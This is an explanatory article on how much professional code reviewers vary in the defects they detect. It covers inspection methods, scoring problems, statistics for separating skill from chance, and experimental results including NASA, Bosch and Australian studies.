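# How much professional code reviewers differ in the defects they find

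## What code reviewers do and how their success is scored

In code review, programmers read a colleague's source code, usually before it becomes part of a product. They look for defects, which are faults that make software behave wrongly, and comment on whether other people will be able to understand and change the code later. Review in some form is now routine at large software companies and in open-source projects. People who read the same code under the same conditions report different shares of its defects, and this variation is the reviewer spread. Measuring it requires some agreement on what a review consists of and what counts as success, and practice on both points has changed since the 1970s.

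### Formal inspection

In 1976 Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, set out a procedure that IBM projects had by then used for about three years. An inspection is a formal review in which trained people read a document or a piece of code alone and then usually meet to compile the defects. Four people make a good-sized team. The moderator, who needs brief special training and preferably comes from an unrelated project, runs the inspection. The other members are the program's designer, the programmer who coded it and a tester. The work has five steps:

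1. **Overview.** The team hears an explanation of the design. Fagan thought this necessary for inspecting a design but not for inspecting code.
2. **Preparation.** Each member studies the code alone, at about 125 lines an hour, together with lists of the error types that recent inspections have turned up most often. The aim is to understand the code, and members find relatively few errors at this stage.
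3. **Inspection.** The team meets, and a reader paraphrases the code at about 150 lines an hour, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. The others interrupt with questions. As soon as the group recognises an error, the moderator notes its type and severity and the reading goes on. The team does not look for solutions.
4. **Rework.** The author fixes the errors.
5. **Follow-up.** The moderator checks that the author has resolved every issue. If rework has touched more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

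Fagan limited sessions to two hours each and two a day, because most teams found errors less efficiently after two hours and recovered only after doing other work for a while. At the rates above, which apply to systems programming, each member needs eight hours of preparation and nearly seven hours of meetings to review a thousand lines of code. A team of four therefore needs about 59 person-hours, not counting the time to fix errors.

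Some later inspections moved the search for defects into the preparation step. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) covers 88 code inspections on a compiler project at Lucent Technologies, a maker of telephone equipment. Reviewers there searched for defects individually, without checklists or assigned technical roles, and wrote each suspected defect on a personal form. Every issue that the code's author accepted at the meeting got a number, and reviewers who had already noted the issue copied that number onto their forms, so the researchers could trace a defect to whoever had found it. Fagan's figures, by contrast, describe whole teams, and he insisted that managers keep inspection results out of performance appraisals.

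### Change review

Most organisations now use a lighter form of review. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird's study of teams at Microsoft, defines modern code review as review that is informal, uses a software tool and happens regularly. Reviewers usually examine a proposed change to existing code, so "change review" is a plainer name. On GitHub and similar platforms, the proposed change is called a pull request, and colleagues read it before it joins the main code.

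*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how code review works at Google. A programmer prepares a change, looks over the differences between the old and new versions and the results of automatic checks, and sends it to one or more reviewers. A reviewer reads the differences in a web browser and attaches written comments to particular lines, without holding a meeting. The programmer answers the comments or uploads a new version, and once the reviewer approves, the change can go into the shared code.

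These reviews differ from Fagan's in scale as well as procedure. Across some nine million changes at Google between 2014 and 2016, the median change modified 24 lines and had one reviewer, and its review took less than four hours from start to finish. More than 80% of changes went through at most one round of corrections. At other companies, changes tend to be larger and two reviewers are more common. Sadowski and colleagues cite a median of 44 lines at the chip maker AMD and 263 in the Lucent inspections.

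Reviewers are harder to score in change review. No rule requires them to follow every branch, so two people with the same title and task may do quite different amounts of reading. The tools store comments and approvals but generally don't reliably record which comments pointed to a defect, so a researcher has to classify the comments afterwards.

### Scoring a reviewer

The *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3* from ASTQB, an American certification board for software testers, defines a defect as a flaw that can cause a component or system to fail to perform its required function. A confusing variable name is not a defect in this sense, though it may lead someone to create one later. A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit, which agrees with the definition in *Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST. Code that does everything its users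 ask can still contain a vulnerability.

A reviewer's detection rate is the share of the known defects in a piece of code that the reviewer reports:

detection rate = known defects reported ÷ all known defects

A false report is an issue that a reviewer reports as a defect but that turns out not to be one. Porter and colleagues classified each issue by what the code's author did about it, using the author's repair form and interviews. If the author had to make a change that affected how the program ran, the issue counted as a true defect. Any other issue that the author fixed counted as "soft maintenance", and an issue that required no action counted as a false positive. This method is practical, but it depends on the author's judgement, because an author who wrongly dismisses a correct finding can cause it to be counted as a false report.

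Suppose two people review the same 200-line change to an online shop's code. The change contains eight known defects, numbered 1 to 8. Defect 8 is a vulnerability, a missing check that lets one customer open another customer's orders.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Issues reported as defects | 5 | 16 |
| Known defects found | 4 (numbers 1, 2, 3, 4) | 4 (numbers 3, 4, 5, 8) |
| Detection rate | 50% | 50% |
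| False reports | 1 | 12 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 80% | 25% |

Both have a detection rate of 50%. The author will be much happier with A, because B's false reports waste two hours at ten minutes each, and after eleven in a row the author may not look hard at the twelfth warning. But B found the vulnerability, which the detection rate counts the same as any other defect. Researchers concerned with security therefore have to count vulnerabilities separately or weight defects by severity.

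The combined result of two reviews also depends on which defects both reviewers find. A and B together find six of the eight, or 75%, because they share only numbers 3 and 4. If both had found numbers 1 to 4, the second review would have added nothing. Their equal scores are weak evidence of equal ability, because luck can easily shift a result by a defect or two when there are only eight to find.

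### The missing denominator

These calculations assume that the code contains eight defects. If four more are discovered a year later, both detection rates fall from 50% to 33%, unless some of the four were among B's supposed false reports, in which case B's rate may even rise. In a real project nobody knows the total. Porter and colleagues note that the defects in the code before an inspection equal those the inspection finds plus those that remain, and that only the number found is observable. They therefore used that number, while conceding that it is a surrogate. A reviewer may report few defects because the review was careless or because the code was good.

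Researchers can plant defects in code themselves, so that they know how many there are when calculating the share each reviewer finds. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* (2021) calls this fault seeding and defines it as intentionally adding defects to a component or system to monitor detection and estimate how many remain. Seeding is the natural choice for comparing reviewers because researchers know each planted defect's location and effect and can give every participant the same set.

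Planting defects makes a review experiment less realistic. Whoever plants them decides how hard they are, and a wrong comparison on one line is much easier to plant than a misunderstanding of what the customer wanted. Easy defects can push everyone's score towards the top and make reviewers look alike. Defects that require knowledge of one specialised library will separate the reviewers who know it from the rest. Participants may also suspect that there is something to find, unlike a reviewer facing the fifth routine change of the day. Finally, the code may contain defects that nobody planted, and if the scorers have no rule for these, a reviewer who spots one is marked as having made a false report.

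The alternative is to wait and count the escaped defects, which are those that passed review and came to light later, in testing or in use. ASTQB's "defect detection percentage" divides the defects found at one stage by the total found at that stage and afterwards by any means. Fagan calculated his best-known figure the same way. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a COBOL program found 38 errors per thousand statements, later work up to the acceptance test found 8 more, and the acceptance test and six months of use found none. Fagan divided 38 by 46 and reported an efficiency of 82%. The total of 46 includes only errors that someone had noticed by then, so an error in a branch that no user reached in those six months is not counted. The method therefore tends to overstate detection, most of all for software that few people use.

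Waiting also makes defects harder to attribute. Porter and colleagues noted that it can be very hard to tell whether a later defect was a mistake in implementing the original requirements or came from an enhancement a customer requested. Version histories only partly solve this problem. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced escaped defects in open-source projects by finding the lines that a later fix altered and the earlier changes that had last touched them. They attributed each defect to the pull request behind most of those lines. This method wrongly attributes a defect to a harmless cleanup if the cleanup was the last change to most of the lines. The researchers picked the strongest candidates in each project and had a language model check these 1,168 pairings. Only 736 passed, so more than a third of the attributions were doubtful.

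Yang and colleagues tested AI review agents, systems that read a code change and its repository and write review findings, on both defects that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged and escaped defects, which people found only afterwards. In its first five comments, the best agent reported 79.6% of the defects caught before merging and 64.2% of the escaped defects. The choice of defects alone can therefore move a score by about 15 percentage points. The original human reviewers of these changes, taken together, would score 100% on the first set and 0% on the second, because the sets are defined by what those reviewers caught and missed. They would score about 50% on the two sets combined, but only because the researchers sampled about equal numbers of defects from each.

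Unfiltered comments from past reviews are an even weaker standard for scoring reviewers. Yang and colleagues object that these comments include nitpicks that developers accepted for social reasons, and omit valid points that the original reviewers never raised. A reviewer who raised those valid points would be marked down for them.

Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake, can estimate the total number of defects without planting any or waiting for more to surface. It uses the overlap between two independent searches, multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of defects in common. For A and B this gives 4 × 4 ÷ 2 = 8, which happens to be right. With three defects in common the estimate would be about five, and with one it would be sixteen. The formula assumes that every defect is equally easy to find, but defects in code vary greatly in this respect.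 Both reviewers find the obvious ones and miss the obscure ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Porter and colleagues called the attempts to use such methods on inspections disappointing.

### What else review is for

Change review has several purposes, whereas Fagan's inspection meeting was meant only to find errors. When Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, 44% gave finding defects as their first reason for reviewing, and 39% gave improving aspects of the code unrelated to correctness, such as readability and consistency. Others wanted to pass on knowledge, keep the team aware of changes, or ensure that more than one person could look after each part of the program. At Google, according to an early employee whom Sadowski and colleagues interviewed, the main reason for introducing review was to make developers write code that other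 developers could understand, and catching bugs was a welcome but secondary benefit.

Only 14% of the comments that Bacchelli and Bird classified concerned defects, but that share does not measure the detection rate. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* makes the same point about a similar figure. A reviewer can find every defect in a change and still write most of their comments about naming.

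A reviewer with a low detection rate can therefore still be useful. A newcomer who misses every defect in a change may learn how the payment system works by reading it, and a reviewer who is bad at spotting faulty logic may still help keep a program readable for years. One senior developer at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird about reviewers who had commented on formatting while missing security problems.

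Finding defects becomes a more pressing part of a reviewer's job when an AI system wrote the code. Yang and colleagues report that developers now spend more time reviewing code than writing it, and that human review cannot keep pace with the output of coding agents. If a person's approval is to be the safeguard, its reliability depends heavily on who the reviewer is. How much do professional programmers differ in the share of defects they find, and how many find enough to be relied on with AI-generated code?

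## How much of a measured difference is chance

Nobody can observe a reviewer's true detection rate, the share they would find of a very large number of comparable defects. An experiment scores each reviewer on perhaps seven or ten defects, and luck affects that score. Carver points out in *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections* (2003) that inspectors' results vary widely even when they use the same technique. To learn how much of such variation comes from skill, one has to work out how much variation there would be among equally good reviewers and subtract it.

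### Luck in a short test

Take a reviewer with a true detection rate of p who faces n defects. Assume that the reviewer has the same chance of noticing each defect, and that noticing one doesn't change the chance of noticing another. The score then behaves like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Its standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from their average, is

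standard deviation of the score = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If a reviewer's true detection rate is 40%, the rate measured on a test with 7 defects has a standard deviation of √(0.24 ÷ 7) = 0.185, or 18.5 percentage points. With 50 defects, it is 6.9 points. Because of the square root, quadrupling the number of defects only halves this spread.

On a test with seven defects, a reviewer with a true detection rate of 40% has a 16% chance of finding at most one defect and a 10% chance of finding five or more. If twenty such reviewers take the test, there is an 84% chance that at least one finds five or more while another finds at most one. Their measured detection rates would then range from 14% or less to 71% or more, even though they are equally skilled. On a test with 50 defects, their measured rates would still typically range from about 27% to 53%.

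### Separating skill from luck

Real reviewers do differ. Let their true rates have mean μ and variance σ², where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Their scores then vary both because the true rates differ and because each score contains luck:

observed variance = σ² + (μ(1 − μ) − σ²) ÷ n

The second term is the coin-toss variance, p(1 − p) ÷ n, averaged over the group. The average of p is μ and the average of p² is μ² + σ², so the average of p(1 − p) is μ(1 − μ) − σ². Rearranging the equation gives the true spread in terms of things a researcher can measure:

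σ² = (n × observed variance − μ(1 − μ)) ÷ (n − 1)

In a hypothetical experiment with 10 defects, the average score is 40% and the standard deviation of the scores is 20 points. The observed variance is 0.20², or 0.04. The true variance is therefore (10 × 0.04 − 0.24) ÷ 9 = 0.0178, which gives a true standard deviation of about 13 points, a third less than the observed one. Even if every participant had a true rate of exactly 40%, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 15.5 points.

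A test's reliability is the share of the observed variance that reflects real differences. Here it is 0.0178 ÷ 0.04, or about 0.44, on a scale from zero, where all the variation in scores is measurement error, to one, where all of it is real. Health services also need to separate real differences from chance when they rate doctors by the share of patients who received the recommended care. Adams explains the method in *The Reliability of Provider Profiling*, a 2009 tutorial for the research organisation RAND, and describes reliability as the ratio of signal to signal plus noise.

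For a group of reviewers like the one in the example, with a mean of 40% and a true standard deviation of 13 points, reliability depends on the length of the test as follows:

| Defects in the test | Standard deviation among equals at 40% | Reliability for this group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 points | 0.07 |
| 7 | 18.5 points | 0.36 |
| 10 | 15.5 points | 0.44 |
| 50 | 6.9 points | 0.80 |
| 113 | 4.6 points | 0.90 |

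Adams cites a rule of thumb from psychological testing that a test needs a reliability of 0.90 to support conclusions about individuals, and 0.70 to 0.80 for groups. By that rule, judging one reviewer from this group would take more than 110 defects, far more than a researcher could plausibly plant in a 200-line change.

Skill can matter even when reliability is low. In *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, Abelson (1985) calculated how much of the variation in a single major-league baseball at-bat comes from differences in batting skill, and found the answer seriously at odds with intuition. He argued that the percentage of variance is a misleading guide to how much skill matters. In code review, too, an advantage that hardly shows on one defect can add up to many fewer escaped defects over a year.

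Reliability also depends on how much the reviewers being tested differ from one another. In a team whose members had similar training, the true standard deviation might be 5 points instead of 13, and the same ten defects would then give a reliability of only about 0.10. A test that separates reviewers well across a whole industry may therefore be useless for ranking five colleagues.

These estimates are uncertain. With twenty participants, an observed standard deviation of 20 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 29 points, and the bottom of that range is about what chance would produce among equally skilled participants. The method of calculation also affects the result, as Nieser and Sox-Harris warn in *Differentiating quality of care across health care providers*. Adams simulated 1,000 doctors with known true pass rates and ten patients each. The average reliability was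 0.51 by the variance formula and 0.47 by a regression of the scores on the true rates. The difference is small, but in real data the true rates are unknown, so the estimates can't be checked against them.

### What a high score means

The number of very good reviewers depends on the shape of the distribution of true rates as well as its standard deviation. The beta distribution, a family of curves set by two numbers, is often used for rates between 0 and 1. Beta(5, 7.5) fits the example, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.13.

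If true rates follow this distribution, about 116 of every 1,000 reviewers will find 7 or more of the 10 defects, but only about 14 have a true rate of 70% or more. Even if all 14 found 7 or more, they would make up only about one in eight of the high scorers. Most of the others have true rates between 50% and 70%, or lower, and scored high by luck.

The best estimate of a reviewer's true rate therefore lies between the reviewer's score and the group's average. It equals the average plus the reliability times the difference between the score and the average. For someone who found 7 of 10 defects, this gives 40% + 0.44 × 30 points, or about 53%. For someone who found 1 of 10, it gives about 27%. On a second test, the top scorers will on average do worse and the bottom scorers better, even if nobody's ability has changed.

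Because scores are partly chance, selecting people by them produces mistakes. Adams calculated that if a health plan labels the top quarter of doctors as high performers using scores with a reliability of 0.45, it misses 42% of the doctors who truly belong in that group and wrongly includes 14% of those who don't. Even at a reliability of 0.90, the figures are 16% and 5.5%. A company that chose its security reviewers with one ten-defect test would make errors at about the rates for 0.45 reliability. Any count of people who can reliably review AI-generated code has to allow for the same effect, because raw scores overstate how many clear a high bar.

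### When the assumptions fail

Like capture–recapture, the coin-toss formula assumes that all defects are equally hard to find. When they are not, chance varies scores on a fixed set of defects less than the formula assumes, so the formula subtracts too much for chance and underestimates the true spread. Suppose that the average reviewer in the worked example has a 60% chance of finding each of five defects and a 20% chance of finding each of the other five, and that reviewers differ by the same amount on both sets. The true standard deviation is then 15 points instead of 13, and the reliability is 0.56 instead of 0.44. This correction applies only if everyone reviews the same code. If people review different code, those with easier assignments can look like better reviewers, and the estimated spread will tend to be too large.

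The formula also assumes that a reviewer finds or misses each defect independently of the others. This fails if, for example, a reviewer slept badly or skipped a file containing four of the ten defects, and so missed several together. Scores then vary more by chance than the formula assumes, so it subtracts too little and overestimates the true spread. In the worked example, a correlation of only 0.07 between any two defects in the same sitting would produce the entire observed standard deviation of 20 points among reviewers with identical long-run rates. Occasionally, dependence makes the formula underestimate the spread instead. This happens if most reviewers stop reading once they have found three defects, because their scores then bunch together.

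A third assumption is that reviewers don't specialise. If eight of ten planted defects involve the timing of parallel processes, programmers who work on such code every day will do well, and the test will overstate how much reviewers differ on code in general. A mixed set of defects can hide differences, because specialists with opposite strengths may get the same total. Reviewers A and B in the online shop example both found four of eight defects but had only two in common.

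### Testing the same people on several pieces of code

To tell a good reviewer from one who was having a good afternoon or happened to know the library, researchers have to test the same people on more than one piece of code. Luck on the first piece does not carry over to the second, and neither do the effects of a bad night's sleep if the sessions are on different days. Specialised knowledge helps on both pieces only if they contain the same kind of defect.

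Suppose each participant reviews two pieces of code with ten defects each, and the scores on both have a standard deviation of 20 points. The correlation between the two sets of scores directly estimates the reliability of one test, without any coin-toss assumption. A correlation of 0.44 would confirm the calculation above. A correlation of 0.20 would mean that the true standard deviation was only about 9 points, and that the single-test estimate of general ability had included the effects of temporary conditions or specialised knowledge. Everyone should review the same pieces, preferably in varying order, so that differences in the difficulty of the code aren't mistaken for differences between people.

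If r is the correlation between reviewers' scores on two pieces of code, the reliability of a reviewer's average over k pieces is kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). Reaching 0.90 takes about 11 pieces when r is 0.44, and 36 when r is 0.20. Few professionals will give researchers that much time. But even two or three pieces allow a check on the single-test estimate if the researchers publish the separate scores as well as the totals. Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues warn in *Mastering Variation in Human Studies* that aggregating results can lead researchers to overrate or underrate a participant or a task.

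Researchers can sometimes get repeated measurements from working projects instead of laboratory experiments. In the Lucent study, Porter and colleagues drew reviewers at random from a pool of 11, with six others standing in occasionally, and collected 233 individual preparation reports. That is many more sessions per person than most experiments collect. But the code differed from one inspection to the next, so they needed a statistical model to separate the reviewers' contribution from the code's.

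### Why the best-to-worst ratio misleads

Popular accounts of differences between programmers usually compare the best with the worst, and the most famous figure is 28 to 1. It comes from an experiment at the System Development Corporation in California, which Sackman, Erikson and Grant described in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* in January 1968. Twelve programmers, with an average of seven years' experience, each wrote and debugged two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations and one to find the path through a maze. The researchers wanted to compare debugging online, at a terminal, with debugging offline, where programmers handed in each run and waited two hours for the result. The slowest participant took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6. On the maze program, the slowest took 26 hours and the fastest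 took 1.

These are the hours people spent repairing their own programs, including time waiting for results. They don't show what share of the defects in a colleague's code a reviewer would find. Early criticism of the experiment concerned its comparison of online and offline debugging. In *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"* (1967), Lampson reviewed an earlier paper on the experiment and judged that the large standard deviations and small sample made the numbers "quite unreliable", but did not dispute that programmers vary widely in ability.

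In *Programmer Variability* (1981), Dickey re-examined the 28 to 1 ratio using the data on individual participants, which the 1968 article had left out. The person who took 170 hours had worked offline in machine language, and the person who took 6 hours had worked online in a high-level language. After allowing for such differences, Dickey attributed a range of only 5 to 1 to the programmers themselves. By then, the 28 to 1 ratio had spread from a 1968 NATO conference to the trade press and several textbooks.

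Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, made a similar correction and got a higher figure. Comparing only people who worked under the same conditions cut the ratio from 28 to 1 to 14 to 1, and leaving out those who used assembly language cut it to 9.5 to 1. (Prechelt's text attributes the 28 to 1 figure to the maze program, but the original article and Prechelt's own table give it for the algebra program.) Prechelt accepted that the corrected ratio still justified talk of an "order of magnitude difference", but objected to comparing extremes at all, because with enough participants somebody will always take a little longer.

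Chance alone can also produce large differences in detection rates between equally able reviewers. If five reviewers each have a 40% chance of finding any given defect, and each reviews code with ten defects, the best typically finds six and the worst two, a ratio of 3 to 1. Among a hundred such reviewers, the best typically finds eight and the worst one, a ratio of 8 to 1. Among two hundred, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds none, which would make the ratio infinite.

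The ratio is also very sensitive to small changes when the worst score is near zero. If the best reviewer finds 20 of 50 defects and the worst finds 2, the ratio is 10 to 1. If the worst had found only 1, the ratio would be 20 to 1, although the gap between the reviewers would be only two percentage points wider. The standard deviation doesn't have this problem, and it doesn't systematically grow with the number of participants.

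Prechelt recommended comparing the median of the slowest quarter with the median of the fastest quarter, and applied this to 1,491 work times from 614 people in 61 experiments or parts of experiments. The slowest quarter typically took two to three times as long as the fastest. Between the slower and faster halves, the ratio was about 2 to 1. Most participants were students, so the figures may understate the differences among professionals, whose training is more varied. But Prechelt also cites a 1984 field study by DeMarco and Lister in which 166 professional developers from 35 organisations performed the same task, and the ratio between halves was 1.9.

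The same data can give very different impressions depending on the statistic used. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) describes a group of Java programmers who spent between 3.8 and 63 hours on the same task, a ratio of about 17 to 1. The programmer at the 75th percentile took only 2.55 times as long as the one at the 25th. Some publications still cite the extreme figures. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) still attributed the 28 to 1 ratio to personal variability, and *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*, published by the software consultancy Construx, cites the 1968 experiment in support of tenfold differences between programmers.

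Comparing the top and bottom quarters of reviewers does not remove the effect of luck in a short test. If reviewers who all have a true detection rate of 40% are tested on ten defects, the median reviewer in the top quarter will typically find six and the median reviewer in the bottom quarter two, again a ratio of 3 to 1. Detection rates therefore still need the variance correction or, better, repeated tests.

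Work times varied less in review than in other kinds of task in Prechelt's collection, although most of the review groups were very small. Prechelt suggested that differences in ability show up mainly in the quality of a review, because reviewers can stop at almost any time and those in some of the experiments were also given a recommended reading speed. Two people who spend an hour on the same code may find very different shares of its defects.

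## Inspection experiments with professional developers

Since the 1970s, researchers have run controlled experiments in which professional developers look for known defects. Most wanted to know which reading or testing method works best, so they focused on each method's average and said less about how much individuals differed.

### The NASA experiments

Carver collected results from several earlier experiments and listed the share of defects that the least and most successful inspectors found in each document. Two of the experiments took place at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995, with a different group of professional software developers each year.

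These developers inspected requirements documents, not code. A requirements document describes what a system must do and is written before the system is designed or programmed. Two of the four documents described everyday systems: a cash machine and a parking garage control system. The other two, NASA A and NASA B, described mathematical software of the kind NASA uses. The researchers had planted defects in all four.

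| Document | Lowest, 1994 | Highest, 1994 | Lowest, 1995 | Highest, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA A | 5% | 28% | 13% | 86% |
| NASA B | 0% | 40% | 6% | 93% |
| Parking garage | 6% | 41% | 18% | 68% |
| Cash machine | 11% | 57% | 7% | 55% |

On NASA B in 1995, one professional found 6% of the defects and another found 93%. Luck can't plausibly explain that gap if the inspectors were equally able and each had an even chance of finding any given defect. A score of 6% is possible only if the document contained at least fifteen defects. With fifteen defects and twenty such inspectors, the chance that one would find at most one defect while another found at least fourteen is about one in 10,000.

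However, some of the range may come from differences in reading method. Each participant inspected one everyday document and one NASA document with the usual NASA procedure, then learned a new technique and inspected the other two. The scores for each document therefore mix two methods. A misunderstanding or a bad day may also explain some of the lowest scores.

The researchers found that the 1994 documents had been hard to understand, and made them more readable for 1995. On the two NASA documents, the highest score then more than doubled, while the lowest rose by only six to eight percentage points. The comparison is loose because different people took part each year, but it suggests that a very difficult document can hide differences between inspectors by keeping everyone's score low.

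These percentages come from requirements inspections and can't be assumed to hold for code. Code inspectors can usually check the code against a design or a list of requirements, while requirements inspectors have no earlier document to check against and have to rely more on their knowledge of the subject.

### Reading with a checklist or from a perspective

An inspector who reads "ad hoc" gets no guidance on what to look for. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, note that most industrial inspections use either ad hoc reading or a checklist. Checklist-based reading works as follows:

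1. The organisation writes a list of yes/no questions, preferably based on its own past defects. One question might be whether the program gives every variable a value before using it.
2. The inspector reads the code and answers each question.
3. If an answer points to a problem, the inspector looks more closely and writes down the location and nature of any defect.

Laitenberger and colleagues see four weaknesses in this method. Inspectors may miss types of defect that are new to the organisation. The lists are often too long and rarely explain how to answer a question. Inspectors don't have to record their reasoning, so others cannot repeat their analysis. Each inspector also has to check everything and can be overwhelmed by detail.

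Perspective-based reading instead gives each inspector the point of view of somebody who will have to work with the document:

1. The inspector receives a perspective, such as that of a tester, and written instructions for it.
2. Following the instructions, the inspector produces something that a person in that role would need. A tester writes test cases. From other perspectives, an inspector may describe what a function does or draw a diagram of which parts of the program call which others.
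3. The inspector answers a short set of questions about the result and writes down any defects that come to light.

In the online shop whose code lets one customer open another's orders, an inspector in the role of tester might write a test in which one customer requests another's order, and notice that nothing prevents it. A checklist would lead an inspector to this vulnerability only if it included a question about permissions. However, the perspective-based method requires extra work in the second step.

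In an early experiment at the German engineering company Bosch, 11 professional developers used the method to review code documents from three perspectives during two training sessions. The researchers hoped that detailed instructions would make success independent of experience. They found no significant difference between inspectors with experience of the programming language or the application and those without it.

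With so few people, that result can't show that experience made no difference. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points and each person had one score, groups of five and six would have to differ by about 25 points for the difference to be statistically significant, so a large advantage could easily have gone undetected.

Laitenberger and colleagues followed up with three studies of 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom. Two people read the same code separately and then met to compile their defects. Pairs using perspectives found more distinct defects than pairs using a checklist, with significantly less effort per defect. This is the best evidence from industry that a reading method can improve results on code. But a pair's total can rise because each person finds more or because the two find different defects, and the 11 developers in the earlier experiment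 had found largely different defects from different perspectives. The gain for pairs therefore doesn't show whether the gap between weak and strong individuals narrowed.

### Experiments on code

*Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (Lott and Rombach, 1996) describes four experiments that compared reading code with testing it. Professionals took part in three of them.

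In Hetzel's 1976 experiment, 39 graduate students and professionals worked on three PL/I programs of 64 to 170 statements, with faults that caused 9, 15 and 25 types of failure. Participants had at most 3.5 or 4.5 hours, depending on the program, and were paid more if they did well. The best performers did two to three times as well as the worst. Participants noticed only about half of the failures that their own work revealed, and those who read the code did worse than those who tested it.

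Myers used a harder, or at least less rewarding, task in 1978. Fifty-nine software developers on a course for IBM employees looked for faults in a 63-statement PL/I program that contained 15. Thirty-two of them tested the program individually for as long as they wanted. The other 27 read it in teams of three, preparing alone and then meeting for up to 90 minutes. On average, participants found only a third of the faults. Myers saw large differences between individuals, but these came mainly from the testers, because the readers' results were pooled by team.

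Basili and Selby's 1987 experiment is more informative about reading. It included 32 professional programmers with 1.5 to 20 years' experience, who received a four-hour tutorial beforehand. They worked on three FORTRAN programs of 147 to 365 lines, with 6, 9 and 12 faults. Each person read one program and tested the other two in different ways. They read by stepwise abstraction, which means working out what the smallest blocks of code do, combining these into a description of the whole program and comparing it with the specification. Reading revealed a larger share of the faults than either kind of testing, but participants found only about half of the faults across all the methods. Because each person read only one program, the experiment can't separate lasting skill in reading from luck or the difficulty of the program.

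*The Significance of Participant Experience when Evaluating Software Inspection Techniques* (McMeekin, von Konsky and colleagues, 2009) reports a later Australian experiment that directly measured how much individuals differ in the defects they find in code. The participants were 26 professionals from local companies and 36 third- or fourth-year university students. They all reviewed the same 200 or so lines of Java, a length suited to a two-hour inspection, with 14 seeded defects. They had a specification and diagrams but could not run the code. Eight of the defects were "delocalised", meaning that an inspector had to look at code in several places to understand them.

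The researchers assigned people in turn to one of three methods: a checklist, use-case reading or usage-based reading. In use-case reading, the inspector works out how the system should respond in a typical situation and follows that situation through the diagrams and the code. Usage-based reading is similar but starts with the most important uses.

| Group and method | People | Average found, of 14 | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
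|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, checklist | 8 | 5.6 | 1.9 | 2 | 8 |
| Professionals, usage-based | 8 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Professionals, use-case | 10 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1 | 7 |
| Students, checklist | 14 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0 | 10 |
| Students, usage-based | 12 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0 | 9 |
| Students, use-case | 10 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 | 5 |

The professionals found between 0% and 71% of the defects, with an average of 36%. Among reviewers using the same one of the three methods, scores had a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. If the reviewers had been equally good, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 13 points. Removing the variance due to chance leaves a standard deviation of roughly 13 points in the reviewers' underlying detection rates.

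This estimate is fragile because it depends heavily on the eight professionals who used usage-based reading, one of whom found no defects while another found ten. The same calculation gives only about 4 points for the checklist group and 6 for the use-case group. In addition, the standard errors for the professionals' totals in the published table don't match the standard deviations. On the other hand, the estimate would be too low if the 14 defects were not equally difficult to find. The experiment is good evidence that professionals' scores on code vary widely, but only weak evidence about how much of that variation comes from lasting differences in skill.

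### Which kinds of experience help

If reviewers differ in skill, their backgrounds might predict who will do well. Carver divided the participants in each experiment into more and less experienced groups and compared how many defects they found. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and Carver presented them as hypotheses for later experiments to test. The results for the NASA professionals were as follows:

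| More of this background | Defects found in 1994 | Defects found in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Years as a developer | More or fewer, depending on the document; slightly more overall | More in most cases |
| Testing software | More with the usual procedure, fewer with perspectives | More in most cases |
| Writing requirements | More in most cases | Fewer in most cases |
| Comfort with reviewing requirements | More in most cases | More in most cases |

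Testing experience has the most support as a predictor of inspection performance. In 1994, many of the differences in its favour were significant among people using the usual procedure. Those with testing experience also did better in two student projects at the University of Southern California and in most comparisons in later Brazilian experiments. Carver recommended including them in inspection teams, reasoning that testers are practised at looking for what could go wrong. But at IBM, Myers found no large, significant correlation between testing experience and the number of faults people found, even though many of them were testing.

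The results for domain knowledge, meaning familiarity with the software's subject, are mixed. In a graduate class at the University of Maryland, people who knew the subject found more defects in requirements but fewer in designs. Carver suggested that experts may fill gaps in a design from what they already know, while newcomers check each point against the requirements. But the experts and newcomers inspected different requirements documents, so the experts' advantage on requirements may have come from the documents. In the Brazilian experiments, whose participants were students and some industrial developers, domain knowledge was associated with better results for people using a checklist and, in all but one case, with worse results for people using perspectives.

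Experience with inspections did not reliably predict how many defects someone would find either. In several classroom studies, people who had done inspections in industry generally found fewer defects than those who had not. All participants had to use a prescribed technique, which may have disrupted the experienced inspectors' usual way of working. By contrast, when five developers at Oracle in Brazil inspected the same design, the one who knew the inspection technique best reported 57 defects and the one who knew it least reported 12. This gap may reflect familiarity with the technique, but because it compares only two people, it may just as well reflect a difference in ability.

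Watching someone else inspect a document first did not help students find more defects. Carver had 26 graduate students work in pairs. One inspected a document while the other observed, and then they switched roles and used a different document. Students who inspected first found an average of 15.8% of the defects, and those who observed first found 15.7%. Several students said observing had made them more confident or efficient.

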